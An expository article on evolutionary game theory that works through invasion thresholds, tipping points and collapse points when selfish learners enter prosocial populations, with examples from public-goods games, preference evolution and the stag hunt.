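# Invasion thresholds and tipping points when selfish learners enter prosocial populations

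## Types, learners and the two thresholds

Evolutionary game theory studies how the make-up of a population changes when its members earn different amounts from dealing with one another. In one case it describes, a few agents that care only about themselves enter a population whose members care, to some degree, how others fare. If higher earnings make a type of agent more numerous, the newcomers' share will grow when they earn more than the residents, perhaps until no residents are left. If the newcomers earn less, they will disappear. They may also grow to a certain share and stop there. The outcome depends on how much each type earns from dealing with its own type and with the other, and in the simplest case one can work it out by hand.

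The question matters only in a social dilemma, where individual and group interests conflict. For two players who each either cooperate or defect, *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets out the usual conditions. Each player earns more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection, a cooperator earns more with another cooperator than with a defector, and players have greed, fear or both as a reason to defect. Greed is present when a player earns more by defecting than by cooperating against a cooperator, and fear when the same is true against a defector. The prisoner's dilemma has both. The stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone, has only fear. The snowdrift game, in which either of two stranded drivers can clear the road for both, has only greed. *A multi-agent reinforcement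 learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021) uses a test that also works for larger groups. Other things equal, a player who contributes more should earn less, while the group earns more.

An agent's type is whatever it tries to maximise, which need not be its own earnings. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), the selfish type maximises only its own material payoff, meaning the reward it actually earns, while the "efficient" type maximises the sum of its own and its partner's payoffs. The efficient type is one example of a prosocial type, which is any agent whose objective gives weight to the payoffs of others. A type is also distinct from an action. A selfish learner adjusts its behaviour only to raise its own payoff, so it will cooperate when that earns it more. Only material payoff determines whether a type spreads, so an agent that takes pleasure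 in its partner's good fortune gains no extra offspring or imitators from that pleasure.

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) separates two processes that run at different speeds. In the short run, each agent keeps its learning rule and uses it to adapt to its partner. In the long run, learning rules become more or less common depending on the payoffs their bearers earned in the short run, either because successful learners have more offspring or because others copy them.

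### The meta-game

*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "meta-game" for a simplified model of a complicated interaction. The model leaves out individual moves and treats the choice among a few styles of play as the game. The paper's example is poker, with "aggressive", "tight" and "passive" as the styles. The same approach works with types in place of styles.

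With two types, prosocial (P) and selfish (S), the meta-game has four payoff entries, a_PP, a_PS, a_SP and a_SS. The first letter marks the earner and the second the partner, so a_PS is what a prosocial agent earns from a selfish partner. When the interaction is too complex for algebra, researchers can estimate these payoffs by simulation. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) describes the simplest method, which is to run each pairing many times and average the payoffs.

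Let s be the selfish share of a large population whose members meet at random. Any agent then meets a selfish partner with probability s, so the two types earn on average

payoff of P = (1 − s) a_PP + s a_PS

payoff of S = (1 − s) a_SP + s a_SS

The replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978, turns these earnings into growth: a type's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. That average is s times the payoff of S plus (1 − s) times the payoff of P. Subtract it from the payoff of S, and what remains is (1 − s) times the gap between the two types. Hence

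ds/dt = s (1 − s) (payoff of S − payoff of P)

The factor s(1 − s) is zero at s = 0 and s = 1, so selection alone cannot bring back a type that has died out. It is also small near those values, so an invasion starts slowly even when the invaders are doing well. The sign of the bracket determines whether s rises or falls.

The equation began as a model of genetic evolution, and *Mentors and Recombinators* (2022) lists many later uses of it for social learning. It belongs to a family of rules under which the behaviour with the higher payoff always has the higher relative growth rate. With only two types, all these rules move the population in the same direction at any given share and differ only in speed, so the results below do not depend on this particular formula.

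### Two tests and four outcomes

When selfish agents are very rare, nearly every partner is prosocial, so prosocial agents resist invasion if a_PP exceeds a_SP. When prosocial agents are very rare, nearly every partner is selfish, so prosocial agents can increase again if a_PS exceeds a_SS.

Ties sometimes occur in practice. If a_PP equals a_SP, both types do equally well against prosocial opponents, so the outcome depends on the rarer encounters with selfish ones. The prosocial population still resists invasion if a_PS exceeds a_SS. This is the second clause in the standard definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy, which Wellman and colleagues also give.

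Crossing the two tests gives four outcomes.

| | Prosocials can return (a_PS > a_SS) | Prosocials cannot return (a_SS > a_PS) |
|---|---|---|
| **Prosocials resist (a_PP > a_SP)** | Prosocials win from any mixed start | Bistability: the starting shares decide |
| **Prosocials do not resist (a_SP > a_PP)** | Coexistence at a stable mix | Selfish agents win from any mixed start |

If prosocial agents always cooperate and selfish agents always defect, the table reproduces the familiar games. A prosocial population then fails to resist selfish agents exactly when the game has greed, and prosocial agents cannot return to a selfish population exactly when it has fear. Selfish agents take over in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt is bistable, and the snowdrift game settles at a mix of both types.

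Under bistability and coexistence there is an interior share at which both types earn the same. Setting the two payoffs equal gives (1 − s)(a_PP − a_SP) = s(a_SS − a_PS), and solving for s gives

s* = (a_PP − a_SP) / [(a_PP − a_SP) + (a_SS − a_PS)]

Under coexistence both differences are negative, the minus signs cancel, and the selfish share settles at s*. Under bistability both differences are positive, and s* is a tipping point, called the selection threshold. The selfish share falls to zero if it starts below s* and rises to one if it starts above it.

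With payoffs a_PP = 6, a_SP = 4, a_PS = 0 and a_SS = 3, a prosocial population resists a few selfish agents, since 6 exceeds 4, but a few prosocial agents cannot spread in a selfish population, since 0 is less than 3. The threshold is a selfish share of 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.4. At a selfish share of 30 per cent, prosocial agents earn 4.2 on average and selfish agents earn 3.7, so the selfish agents die out. At 50 per cent, prosocial agents earn 3.0 and selfish agents earn 3.5, so the prosocial agents die out.

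Selection depends on what each type earns across all its meetings, so comparing a_SP with a_PS, the payoffs when the two types meet each other, is not enough to show which type will spread. In the example, a selfish agent earns 4 from such a meeting and its partner earns nothing, yet selfish agents die out whenever they start below 40 per cent. In every game McAvoy and colleagues simulated, a selfish learner earned at least as much as its fair-minded partner, but selfish learning still went extinct in many of those games.

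Chassang's (2026) model of an economy of AI farmers, in *Interactive Alignment*, has the same structure. Each farm must trade with another to produce anything, then divides its output between humans and its own expansion. A farm spreads in proportion to what it invests. Suppose the prosocial farms send a fraction h to humans and trade only with farms that do the same. Two prosocial farms each keep 1 − h, a mixed pair produces nothing, and two selfish farms each keep 1. The formula then gives s* = (1 − h)/(2 − h), or one third when h is a half. The selfish type has the wider basin of attraction because prosocial farms grow less when they send output to humans. If the prosocial farms trade with everyone instead, a selfish farm keeps 1 from every trade and a prosocial farm keeps 1 − h, so the prosocial type fails both tests and selfish farms take over from any starting share. In a finite population,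 chance can also carry a few invaders past a threshold they would not otherwise reach.

A threshold computed from simulated payoffs is subject to estimation error. Tuyls and colleagues prove that if no estimated payoff is off by more than ε, then at any equilibrium of the estimated game, no player could gain more than 2ε in the true game by switching strategies. This result does not limit how far the threshold s* may move. In the numerical example, errors of up to 0.25 in each payoff could put the threshold anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. When the two differences in the formula are small, modest noise can change the outcome from bistability to dominance.

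### Reading a payoff curve

Many interactions involve more than two agents, and the two-by-two matrix then becomes a table with a row for every possible group composition. A plot of the payoffs, called a payoff curve or Schelling diagram, is often easier to read. It goes back to Schelling (1973), *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, which studies binary choices where each person's decision affects everyone else. Schelling opened with ice hockey players who would not individually choose to wear helmets, partly out of vanity and partly for fear of losing an edge, even after a player had suffered a serious head injury.

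The horizontal axis shows how many of the other players cooperate. One curve shows what the remaining player earns by cooperating, and the other shows what that player earns by defecting. *Statistical discrimination in learning agents* (2021) explains one point on such a plot. In its game, modelled on a repeated stag hunt, players either always paddle (cooperate) or always flail (defect). If three of the five other players paddle, a newcomer earns about 800 by paddling and about 490 by flailing.

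The higher curve at any point marks the better choice there. If the defection curve is higher at the far right, where everyone else cooperates, the game involves greed. If it is higher at the far left, where nobody else cooperates, the game involves fear. If the curves cross and cooperation is higher to the right of the crossing, cooperating pays once enough others do it, as in the stag hunt. If cooperation is higher only to the left, it pays when few others do it, as in the snowdrift game. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024) plots both shapes for grid-world versions of the two games. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) measured the curves with groups of five agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna language model, some instructed to cooperate and the rest to defect. In the harvesting game, defection paid more at every point. In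 the clean-up game, where apples grow only if someone cleans, a lone cooperator earned more than a defector among defectors, so the game showed no fear.

In an invented example, five farmers can each put 3 units of labour into a dam. The dam holds if at least three of them do, and every farmer then gains 10, whether or not they helped.

| Other farmers who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
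| Earnings of a contributor | −3 | −3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Earnings of a non-contributor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The farmer gains from contributing only in the middle column, where their own effort changes the outcome. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) defines the minimum viable coalition as the smallest number of cooperators who each do better than a defector does when all defect. Here that number is three.

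A farmer deciding whether to contribute should compare payoffs within one column of the plot, where the number of contributing neighbours is fixed. With two contributing neighbours, the farmer earns 7 by contributing and 0 by not contributing, because the dam fails without that farmer's labour. Comparing members of the same group instead is an easy mistake. In a group with three contributors, each contributor earns 7 and each non-contributor earns 10, but these payoffs come from different columns because a contributor has two contributing neighbours and a non-contributor has three.

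### Where selection turns and where the group collapses

The payoff curves do not show the group's total return, which has to be added up separately. This total may fall sharply at a second critical share, the collapse point.

Suppose random groups of five farmers form from a large population in which prosocial farmers always contribute and selfish farmers never do. Contributing always costs a farmer 3 and earns an extra 10 if exactly two of the other four contribute. On average across the possible groups, non-contributors earn more when the selfish share is below about 34 per cent, contributors earn more between 34 and 66 per cent, and non-contributors earn more again above 66 per cent. Selfish farmers can therefore invade a population of contributors, and their share settles at about one third. If the selfish share exceeds the selection threshold of 66 per cent, everyone ends up selfish.

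The group's return falls fastest when half the population is selfish. If a shock raises the selfish share to 55 per cent, earnings drop to 2.7 a head, from 5.8 at the stable mix, and the population appears to have collapsed. Selection still favours contributors at that share, however, so the population will recover. If another shock raised the share to 70 per cent, the population would not recover.

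If the cost of contributing rises from 3 to 4, there is no selection threshold. The probability that exactly two of four neighbours contribute is at most 0.375, so the expected gain from being decisive is at most 3.75, which is below the cost. Contributors therefore earn less at every share. The group's return still falls fastest at one half, and a population that starts with a few selfish agents will pass through this collapse point without any change in the direction of selection.

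The two points can differ because the selection threshold depends on the difference between the types' earnings, while the collapse point depends on everyone's total earnings. In the two-player meta-game with fixed entries, the total is quadratic in the selfish share s, so it cannot drop abruptly. With the earlier numbers, the average return is 6 − 8s + 5s², which falls from 6 at s = 0 to 3.6 at the selection threshold of s = 0.4 and reaches its minimum of 2.8 at s = 0.8. The decline is smooth through the threshold, so someone tracking only the group's earnings would miss the point at which the prosocial type is bound to die out.

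The effect of selfish farms also depends on whose return one counts. In Chassang's two-type economy, the output that reaches humans falls steadily as selfish farms spread. Total output drops to half when the two types are equally common, because mixed pairs refuse to trade, and recovers fully once every farm is selfish. In his simulations with language-model farmers, farms that began with the strictest trading rules kept sending output to humans for longer than the others, but that output then fell more steeply. The drop is steep over time because, past the threshold, each gain in the selfish share widens the selfish farms' lead and so speeds up the next gain. A sharp drop over rounds therefore doesn't prove that output falls sharply as the selfish share rises.

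### Entries that change with learning

So far selfish agents have mostly defected and prosocial agents have cooperated. Equating motives with behavior in this way is the weakest part of the picture. In a repeated game where a player can lose 1 to give the partner 2, a selfish learner facing an unconditional cooperator does best to give nothing and collect 2 every round. If the partner gives only after receiving, holding back earns the learner 2 once and nothing afterwards, while giving every time earns it 1 a round for as long as the game lasts, so it will learn to give out of self-interest.

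If the prosocial agent cooperates unconditionally, a_SP is 2 and a_PS is −1. If it cooperates conditionally, both settle at 1, as does a_PP. If two selfish learners end in mutual defection, as McAvoy and colleagues found they usually do, a_SS is 0. The first test is then a tie, which the rare meetings between selfish agents break in favor of the prosocial agents. Prosocial agents can therefore resist invasion and return to a selfish population, even though the selfish agents are as selfish as before. One has to let each pairing learn before measuring the entries, because assuming them from the names of the types decides the outcome in advance.

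The time allowed for learning can also reverse the result. McAvoy and colleagues computed the four entries for this same giving game after different numbers of learning steps. They set selfish learners against fair-minded ones, who raise the pair's total payoff when earnings are nearly equal and narrow the difference when they are not. With little time to learn, selfish learning won outright. With somewhat more, the contest became bistable, and with more still, fair-minded learning took over from almost any starting mix. A fair-minded learner loses payoff early on while teaching its partner, and a short measurement includes that loss but misses the later gain.

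The problem is harder when the four numbers themselves depend on the mix of types in the population. McAvoy and colleagues have each agent learn with a fixed partner. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead studies very large populations whose agents learn from encounters with random others, and some of these agents take into account how their own behaviour shapes what the other party learns. These opponent-aware learners draw the naive learners towards the prosocial action only when enough of them are present. What a selfish agent learns to do then varies with the share of the other type, so no single matrix describes the population. Finding the crossing means training the whole population at several values of s and recording what each type earns at each, which is laborious but straightforward. The same runs also give the group's total return. If many selfish learners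 stop cooperating at about the same share, that total should drop there, whether or not the two payoff lines cross nearby.

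## One-shot public goods: hidden and visible preferences

When strangers meet only once, nobody can reward or punish a partner in a later round, so a selfish learner only needs to find out which action earns it the most. The linear public-goods game is the simplest such case, and researchers have since tested language models on it. Groups of four form at random from a large population. Each member has 1 unit and either keeps it or puts it into a common pot. The pot is doubled and split equally among all four, including those who put nothing in.

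Each unit in the pot returns 0.5 to each of the four members, so a player who contributes a unit loses 0.5 and gives the other three a total of 1.5. A selfish player therefore keeps the unit. A player who gives weight w to the others' payoffs contributes if w is above one third, and the players above this threshold are the altruists of this game. Neither type needs to know what the rest of the group is doing, because a unit returns the same amount however much is already in the pot.

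At a selfish share of s, a player's three companions include 3(1 − s) altruists on average, and each of them is worth 0.5 to everyone in the group. Hence

payoff of an altruist = 0.5 + 1.5(1 − s)

payoff of a selfish player = 1 + 1.5(1 − s)

The gap is 0.5 at every value of s. A lone selfish player among altruists earns 2.5 against their 2, and a lone altruist among selfish players earns 0.5 against their 1, so altruists can neither resist an invasion nor return after one. There is no selection threshold, because the two payoff lines are parallel. (Inside any one mixed group the free-riders are ahead by a full 1. Half of that lead disappears across the population, since an altruist's group always has at least one contributor in it, the altruist.)

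The replicator equation becomes ds/dt = 0.5 s(1 − s), so the ratio of selfish players to altruists grows by a factor of e every two time units. If selfish players start at 1 per cent of the population, a ratio of 1 to 99, they reach one half after 2 ln 99, or about 9.2, time units and 99 per cent after another 9.2.

The average return, 2 − s, falls in a straight line from 2 to 1 as the selfish share s rises, so there is no collapse point either. The decline still looks sudden over time. After 4.6 time units, half the time needed to reach an even split, the selfish share is only 9 per cent and the average return is still 1.91. Removing nearly all the selfish players at that point, leaving 1 per cent, would only delay the invasion by 4.6 time units. Selfish players spread faster in larger groups. With a multiplier r and groups of n, the gap is 1 − r/n, so in groups of ten with r still 2, it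 is 0.8 and the selfish share reaches one half in 5.7 time units.

### When more altruists lower the total

Every altruist who replaces a selfish player in this game adds 1 to the total. In some other games, having more altruists lowers the population's average payoff. Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024) study which games allow this in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*. In their model, a large population plays a two-player game with two actions. Selfish players choose the action that pays them more. Altruists choose the action that would raise the population's average payoff, given what everyone is currently doing. A game shows altruistic perversity if the worst equilibrium of the mixed population has a lower average payoff than the best equilibrium of an all-selfish one.

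Their example is a prisoner's dilemma with unusual numbers. Two cooperators earn 21 each and two defectors 20 each, so cooperation gains very little. A cooperator who meets a defector earns 1, and the defector earns 22. If a share u of the population cooperates, the average payoff is

20 − 17u + 18u²

The average payoff per player falls from 20 when everyone defects to about 16 when 47 per cent cooperate, and then climbs to 21 when everyone cooperates. The first cooperators lower the average because they mostly meet defectors, and a mixed pair earns 23 in total, whereas two defectors earn 40.

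When altruists make up less than 47 per cent of the population, they see that cooperating would lower the average, so they defect like everyone else and the average stays at 20. Above 47 per cent there are several equilibria. In the worst, exactly 47 per cent of the population cooperates, no altruist can raise the average by changing their behaviour slightly, and the population is 20 per cent poorer than if everyone were selfish.

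Hill and colleagues prove that perversity can occur only if the average payoff is a convex function of the share of cooperators, meaning that its curve bends upwards. In a two-player game, the curve bends upwards when a cooperator and a defector who meet earn less in total (here 23) than one member of a cooperating pair and one member of a defecting pair combined (here 21 + 20). There must also be enough altruists to reach the bottom of the curve. Where the curve bends downwards, altruists can only help. In the paper's second example, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 2 each, and a mixed pair earns 1 and 6. Altruists there stop at 75 per cent cooperation because a mixed pair earns more in total than two cooperators do. The average is then 3.1 instead of 2. The public-goods average is a straight line, so it has no low point where altruists could get stuck.

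The worst equilibrium is unstable. Altruists at the bottom of the curve will move off it as soon as a few more of them happen to cooperate, since cooperation then raises the average. Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, makes the point in general form for groups whose members all give the same weight to others: more altruism can lower everyone's payoff only when the equilibrium is unstable. In mixed populations, however, altruists can also lose at a stable equilibrium. Suppose 60 per cent of players are altruists, who all cooperate, and the selfish 40 per cent defect. No altruist wants to change, since one cooperator fewer would lower the average, and a small disturbance does not dislodge them. The average payoff is 16.3, with altruists earning 13 and selfish players 21.2. Players in an all-selfish population would earn 20, so only the altruists are worse off.

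If selection then acts on these payoffs, a few selfish players in a population of cooperating altruists will spread, and the average payoff will fall from 21 towards 16. When the selfish share reaches about 53 per cent, cooperation no longer raises the average, and altruists who adjust quickly will all stop cooperating at once. The average payoff then jumps to 20. Both types now defect and earn the same, so selection stops, with nearly half of the population still holding altruistic preferences.

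### When partners can see the preference

So far, players have known nothing about each other's motives. Economists began studying what happens when they do while asking where preferences come from. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed in 1992 that evolution selects preferences. In the indirect evolutionary approach, as Güth and Hartmut Kliemt named it in 1998, each player has a preference and acts rationally on it. Material payoffs still determine which types spread, so selection acts on behaviour only through the preferences behind it. In Güth and Yaari's example, a small two-player game whose players knew each other's preferences, a taste for reciprocity was stable.

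Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, applied the approach to altruism. In their game each of two players chooses a level of effort, and earns

own effort × (m + κ × partner's effort − own effort)

where m is a positive constant and κ measures how much the partner's effort adds to the value of one's own. Take m = 6 and κ = 0.5, as for two business partners whose work makes each other's more productive. A selfish player's best reply is 3 plus a quarter of the partner's effort. An altruist who gives weight 1/3 to the partner's payoff takes account of the benefit that its own effort brings to the partner, and its best reply is 3 plus a third of the partner's effort.

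Two selfish players settle at an effort of 4 and earn 16 each. Two of these altruists settle at 4.5 and earn 16.88 each. When an altruist meets a selfish player and each knows the other's type, the altruist chooses 4.36. The selfish player expects this extra effort, which makes its own effort more valuable, so it raises its effort from 4 to 4.09. The altruist works harder than would maximize its own payoff given its partner's effort, but because the partner also works harder, the altruist earns 16.07, slightly more than a selfish player earns against another selfish player.

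The four entries of the meta-game, worked out with visible and with hidden types, show how much depends on that response.

| | Types visible | Types hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist among altruists | 16.88 | 16.88 |
| Lone selfish player among altruists | 16.74 | 17.02 |
| Selfish player among selfish players | 16.00 | 16.00 |
| Lone altruist among selfish players | 16.07 | 15.89 |

Altruists pass both tests when types are visible, and they take over from any mixed start, but they fail both when types are hidden. A selfish newcomer among altruists chooses an effort of about 4.1 in either case. If its partners can see its type, they cut their effort from 4.5 to 4.36, and the newcomer earns less than the altruists earn from one another. If they can't, they keep their effort at 4.5, and the newcomer earns more than they do. A visible preference works as a commitment because rational partners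 know the altruist will put in more effort than is in its own interest, and they adjust to that.

Evolution does not lead to full altruism. Two players who gave equal weight to both payoffs would each choose an effort of 6 and earn 18, the most each can earn when both choose the same effort. In a population of such players, a newcomer who gave the other player's payoff a weight of 1/3 would earn 18.72 and spread, even though the population's average would then fall to 16.88. The only stable weight is κ/(2 − κ), which is 1/3 for κ = 0.5 and comes close to full altruism only as κ approaches 1. Alexander Possajennikov published this result in 2000, and *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, restates it.

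The result also depends on the type of game. As Bester and Güth put it, "Altruism and self-interest are context dependent". When κ is positive, the two players' efforts are strategic complements, meaning that more effort by one makes the other want to do more as well. When κ is negative, they are strategic substitutes, so one player does less when the other does more. Bester and Güth compared only altruistic and selfish attitudes. Bolle (2000), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, and Possajennikov also allowed for envy and spite, and found that evolution favours spite when κ is negative.

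Setting κ at −1 turns the game into a textbook model of two firms that sell the same product, with output in place of effort. Two selfish firms produce 2 each and earn 4 each. The stable weight is now −1/3, so a firm of the stable type is less satisfied the more its rival earns. When such a firm meets a selfish one, it produces 2.4, the selfish rival cuts its output to 1.8, and the spiteful firm earns 4.32, so spite spreads. The commitment works exactly as it does for the altruist, but once both firms are spiteful, each produces 2.25 and earns 3.38, less than two selfish firms would. Visible motives can therefore favour spite as well as kindness, and citing Bester and Güth only for kindness omits half of their result.

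### Visibility without a response

In the linear public-goods game, making types visible changes nothing for the altruists described above. A selfish player who knows that all three companions are altruists still loses 0.5 by contributing, and an altruist who knows that all three are selfish still contributes, because they gain 1.5 from it. The gap therefore stays at 0.5, and selfish players still reach one half in 9.2 time units. Visibility benefits the altruist in Bester and Güth's game because the partner's best reply slopes upwards, whereas in the linear game it is flat.

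Visibility matters here only if someone's behaviour depends on what they see. Suppose the altruists contribute only when all three companions are visibly altruists of the same kind, and otherwise keep their unit. These discriminating altruists earn 2 in a group of their own kind and 1 in any other. A selfish player always earns 1, since nobody contributes in a group that contains one. The discriminating altruists' advantage is therefore (1 − s)³, the probability that all three companions are of their kind. This is positive whenever the selfish share s is below one, so selfish players can no longer invade.

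Discriminating altruists can also, in principle, return to a selfish population. But if they make up 1 per cent of it and groups of four form at random, they meet three of their own kind only once in a million games, so their average advantage is one millionth of a unit. Under the replicator equation, they would take about 338,000 time units to grow from 1 per cent to one half, whereas selfish players took 9.2 time units to make the same gain against unconditional altruists. Starting from 10 per cent, discriminating altruists would take about 390. In a real population, chance or a small payoff disadvantage would decide the outcome long before selection did.

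In a repeated game, visible preferences are less necessary because a partner can learn from experience how a player behaves. The fair-minded learners in McAvoy and colleagues' work gain their advantage this way.

### What holds in general

Several theorems extend these examples to wide classes of games, and they have the same result when preferences are hidden. *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (Ok and Vega-Redondo, 2001) considers a society that splits into subgroups whose members interact, under any dynamic in which higher payoffs mean faster growth. If there are many subgroups and nobody can observe anyone's preferences, players who care only about their own payoff resist small invasions in essentially any standard environment, and in a large set of environments they win from any starting mix.

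That condition matters, as a variant of the public-goods game shows. If the pot grows sixfold instead of twofold, each unit returns 1.5 to its contributor, so selfish players all contribute and earn 6. A spiteful newcomer who withholds its unit earns only 5.5, but reduces its three companions' payoffs to 4.5. If the population consists of two groups, the other players now earn 5.36 on average, so the spiteful player does better than they do and spreads. With three groups the others earn 5.59 on average, and spite no longer spreads. Selection works on relative payoffs, so hurting others helps a player spread only if the victims are a large enough share of its competitors, which they are not when there are many groups.

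Ely and Yilankaya (1997), in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, describe behaviour rather than motives. When players meet at random, each acts optimally on its own preferences, and selection follows material payoffs, the overall distribution of actions must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, meaning that no player could earn more by switching alone. Otherwise, some action would earn more than the average, and a newcomer who preferred that action would always take it. Others could not see this preference and adjust to it, so the preference would spread.

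The only Nash equilibrium of the linear game is that nobody contributes, so with hidden preferences contributions must vanish in the long run. Selection removes altruistic preferences only if they change behavior, however. A player who gives the others a weight of 0.3, just below the one-third threshold for contributing, keeps its unit in every game, earns what a selfish player earns, and can survive indefinitely.

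*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) gives the most complete statement. Pairs meet at random, any preference can arise by mutation, and a player may observe the opponent's preference always, never or with some probability in between. If players never observe preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, and every strict equilibrium (one where a player who switches alone does definitely worse) is stable. If they always observe them, a stable outcome must be efficient. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* reports that efficiency is still necessary when preferences are almost always visible, and that self-interested play is still necessary when they are almost always hidden.

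The proof that a stable population must be efficient when preferences are visible uses the same mechanism as the discriminating altruists above. Suppose a population is stuck in an inefficient pattern, and a mutant appears that behaves exactly like the residents when it meets a resident but plays the efficient actions when it meets another mutant. It earns as much as the residents do against residents and more against other mutants, so it spreads. This is known as the "secret handshake". In Bester and Güth's game, such a mutant can invade the stable altruists, who earn 16.88 from each other when 18 was possible, and the spiteful firms as well.

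The theorem gives a condition that any stable outcome must meet, but it does not guarantee that an efficient and stable outcome exists. It also assumes a very wide range of possible mutants, including ones that recognise their own kind and follow a separate plan when they meet. If preferences can vary only along a single scale from spite to altruism, as in Possajennikov's model, no such mutant appears and inefficient preferences can last.

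### The cost of a complicated preference

The handshake requires a player to read its partner and keep two plans ready. DiGiovanni and colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk ask what happens if these abilities carry a penalty. They first add a rival that earlier models left out, a player that commits to a fixed action and ignores its partner's preferences.

In the effort game above, an altruist of the stable type replies to a player who always chooses 4.5 by also choosing 4.5. The fixed player therefore earns 16.88, exactly what the altruists earn from each other, so selection favors neither type and the altruistic preference is no longer the only stable choice. If rational calculation lowers fitness slightly more than a fixed habit does, the habit spreads. But fixed players do not respond to others' choices, so a newcomer who always chooses 4.125, the selfish best reply to 4.5, earns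 17.02 and takes over. Later newcomers choose progressively lower efforts until the population reaches 4, the Nash equilibrium among selfish players. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove the corresponding result that, in a single game with such fitness penalties, the only evolutionarily stable strategy is to play the material game's equilibrium action out of habit.

DiGiovanni and colleagues also report a result in the opposite direction. An agent that relies on habits needs a separate one for each game it plays, while a single preference can determine its action in every game. They therefore penalize each strategy for the number of parameters that are specific to a game. When this penalty is large enough, their simulated populations converge on rational players with altruistic or spiteful preferences, much as Bester and Güth, and also Possajennikov, had predicted. The size of the penalty required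 and the strength of the altruism or spite depend on the mix of games.

This is the weaker of the two results because it rests on numerical experiments under one evolutionary dynamic. It also keeps the assumption that players know each other's preferences. The authors defend that assumption by citing work in which players who meet repeatedly learn each other's preferences, but they concede that players often have reason to send misleading signals.

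Complexity costs also stop the secret handshake, because a mutant that imitates the residents but has a separate strategy for its own kind is more complex than a resident with one fixed habit. In the public-goods game, even a tiny complexity cost creates a threshold where there was none. If reading its companions reduces a discriminating altruist's payoff by 0.001 per game, its net advantage is (1 − s)³ − 0.001, where s is the selfish share of the population. This is positive only when s is below 90 per cent. Discriminating altruists still resist a selfish invasion easily, but they cannot recover once their share falls below 10 per cent.

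### Choosing one's partners

All of this assumes that groups form at random. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) keep preferences hidden but let players meet their own type more often than by chance. Evolution then favours a mixture of self-interest and a concern for doing what would be right if everyone did the same. The weight on that concern equals the degree of non-random matching.

In their model the matching rule is imposed from outside, whereas in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* agents choose their own partners. Each pair agrees on how to play, and the arrangement is stable if no two agents could both do better by leaving their partners for one another. Both selfish and efficient agents are vulnerable in this setting. Selfish agents can remain in an equilibrium that wastes payoff, while efficient agents, who maximise the pair's total payoff, accept any division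 of it and so end up with bad bargains. Agents who maximise a weighted average of the two objectives are also vulnerable, since for every such average there is a game in which they do worse than some rival type.

Ranking the objectives does work. One successful type puts efficient play first and, among efficient outcomes, prefers those that give it a higher payoff. If its members get too little, they leave, find each other and split the maximum equally, which requires that they can recognise one another. When types are hidden and agents see only public labels, an agent who proposes a new match risks that strangers will accept and then behave differently. That risk can keep members of the type in a bad match, and in many games the type falls behind.

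When preferences are hidden, the type that survives is parochial. It gets satisfaction only from dealing with its own kind, and with them it maximises the joint payoff. Outsiders who accept its proposal cannot disrupt its plan, because it expects no satisfaction from a match with them, whether it stays or leaves. In every stable arrangement, agents pair with others who carry the same label, and everyone whose label may include parochial agents plays efficiently. The parochial type earns on average at least as much as any competitor, whatever its share of the population.

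The theorem concerns pairs, but the same reasoning applies to groups of four in the public-goods game. If parochial contributors can find one another, they earn 2 whatever their share of the population, while selfish players earn 1. With that advantage, they grow from 1 per cent of the population to half in 4.6 time units. Discriminating altruists needed 338,000, entirely because their groups formed at random.

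This speed depends on the strong assumption that search is free and nothing prevents two willing agents from finding each other. The theorem also compares payoffs in arrangements that have already settled, and the account of how a population might sort itself is only informal. "At least as much" allows a tie, so in a game whose selfish equilibrium is already efficient, parochial agents have nothing to gain over selfish ones and need not replace them. Since parochial agents' goodwill stops at the edge of their own group, a population of several parochial types could be efficient within each type but have no cooperation between types.

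## The stag hunt: a tipping point that one prosocial learner can move

In the stag hunt, a selfish player will cooperate if it expects enough others to do the same, so a few agents can change what everyone else does. In the linear public-goods game, by contrast, it keeps its unit however many others contribute. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, trained agents on a version in which two hunters earn 2 each and a forager earns 1 whatever its partner does. A player who hunts alone earns g, which may be negative because the stag gores a lone hunter. Both players hunting and both players foraging are Nash equilibria, and although the first earns them more, foraging avoids the risk of hunting alone.

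### When hunting pays

Let g be −2, and let p be the probability that the partner hunts. Hunting earns 2p − 2(1 − p) on average and foraging earns 1, so a selfish learner hunts only if p is above 75 per cent. In a large population with random partners, p is the share of the population that hunts.

A prosocial learner that weighs both payoffs equally values each outcome at the average of the two. Joint hunting is worth 2, joint foraging 1, and a mixed outcome −0.5, the average of −2 and 1. If its partner hunts with probability p, hunting is worth 2p − 0.5(1 − p) and foraging −0.5p + (1 − p), so hunting is better when p is above 37.5 per cent. This threshold is lower than a selfish learner's because the prosocial learner counts the harm that foraging does to a partner who hunts.

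In this version of the game, the prosocial threshold is half the selfish one for any g. If g is 0, the prosocial threshold is 25 per cent and the selfish one is 50 per cent. If g is −8, they are 45 and 90 per cent. A learner with equal weights therefore hunts if it thinks its partner is at least 50 per cent likely to hunt, however dangerous the stag is.

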